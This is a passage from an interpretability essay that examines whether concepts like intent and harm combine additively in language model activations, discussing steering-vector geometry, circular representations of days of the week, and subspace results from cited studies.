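Overlap may also help explain why a steering vector works on some prompts and fails on others. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assume that each concept has a fixed direction, but that different concepts' directions can overlap. For a given prompt, the axis of the cylinder is the vector from the prompt's activation to the activation of a fluent text that expresses the desired concept. The ideal steering vector would lie along this axis.

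Researchers normally compute a steering vector by averaging over many texts, so it points somewhat away from the axis of any one prompt. Gao and colleagues describe this deviation by its direction in the plane perpendicular to the axis. Deviations in some sectors of this plane help the concept appear in the output, while deviations in others delay or suppress it. If the axis is (1, 0, 0), the steering vectors (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, −0.5, 0) both have a cosine of 0.89 with it, but one may work much better than the other.

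In tests on Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat with 100 concepts, shrinking the part of the vector perpendicular to the axis increased the steering strength needed for the concept to appear and kept the text coherent at higher strengths. The axis didn't predict which sectors would help. Among pairs of prompts for the same concept, the similarity of their axes had almost no correlation (−0.034) with the difference in required strength.

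That last result fits the hypothesis, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that the required strength is hard to measure. The evidence for the cylinder's shape has a similar weakness. To find the axis, Gao and colleagues optimised 20 steering vectors for each prompt and looked for the main direction among them. All 20 started as longer or shorter copies of the same vector, so one direction would probably have dominated anyway.

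The main experiments didn't add vectors for two different concepts, so they don't test whether intent and harm add up. If the hypothesis is right, a sum and a direct vector could affect the same prompt quite differently even if the cosine between them is 0.9. Even a sum that exactly equaled the direct vector wouldn't guarantee reliable steering, because the direct vector itself would work on some prompts and not others.

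### Days on a circle

Some concepts, such as the days of the week, have no single direction. Lee and colleagues report that Engels and colleagues found the circle of days mentioned earlier, along with a circle of months, in the middle layers of GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. Other researchers found that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and LLaMA3 8B arrange numbers in a spiral when adding two-digit numbers.

On a circle, no single vector can mean "one day later". Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78). The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78), but the step from Thursday to Friday is (0, −0.87), which points in nearly the opposite direction (cosine −0.90). Adding the Monday-to-Tuesday step to Thursday gives (−1.28, 1.21), which is outside the circle and still closest to Thursday.

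A matrix that rotates the plane by a seventh of a turn also solves this problem. It moves each day to the next one, and applying it twice moves each day forward by two.

Nobody appears to have shown that models represent intent or harm on a circle, but even a slight curve would matter. Suppose a model represents blame as a position on a quarter circle, with a harmless accident at 0 degrees, a harmless deliberate act at 30, an accidental harm at 60 and a deliberate harm at 90. The amounts of blame add exactly, since 30 + 60 = 90, but the vectors don't because they are straight lines between points on a curve. The cosine between the sum and the direct vector is 0.94, and the interaction vector accounts for 13% of the direct vector's squared length.

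### Does it help that the circle lies in a plane?

Defenders of linear representation can reply that the days of the week are still represented linearly, but in two dimensions instead of one. A probe with two outputs can recover both coordinates of each day, and every day is a weighted sum of the same two directions. Zhang and McCoy make a similar case for tensor products, which they call "multi-dimensionally linear".

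This defence works for claims about decoding and can work for addition between separate subspaces. If the day lies in one plane and the language of the text varies along a direction outside it, the change from Monday to Tuesday and the change from English to French could add exactly. The defence doesn't work for addition within the plane, because the step from one day to the next depends on the starting day.

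Identifying a subspace also reveals little about how the concepts inside it combine. In the malice example, a researcher could call the whole three-dimensional space the subspace for intent and harm, but the sum would still lack the malice component.

Zhang and McCoy's results suggest that the difference matters in real models. They also trained sparse autoencoders on the same sentences, with one feature for each of the 159 word-role pairs. The autoencoders can adjust the strength of each feature to fit the activation. The tensor product formula receives only the words and their roles, so each pair is either present or absent.

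| Model | Variance explained, adjustable strengths | Variance explained, present or absent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.8% | 70.5% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 98.9% | 64.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.1% | 74.2% |

The activations lie almost entirely in a subspace that is small compared with the models' thousands of dimensions. But the words and their roles aren't enough to predict where in that subspace an activation falls, at least with this formula. The comparison is imperfect, because the two methods use different directions and the formula's fit may not be the best possible. Still, part of the gap could come from interactions, where a feature's strength depends on the rest of the sentence.

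Even if addition fails, a subspace for intent and harm would be useful for monitoring, because researchers could train a detector inside it with fewer examples than they would need in the full activation space. They would still need some examples of intent to harm, though, and addition was supposed to make those examples unnecessary.
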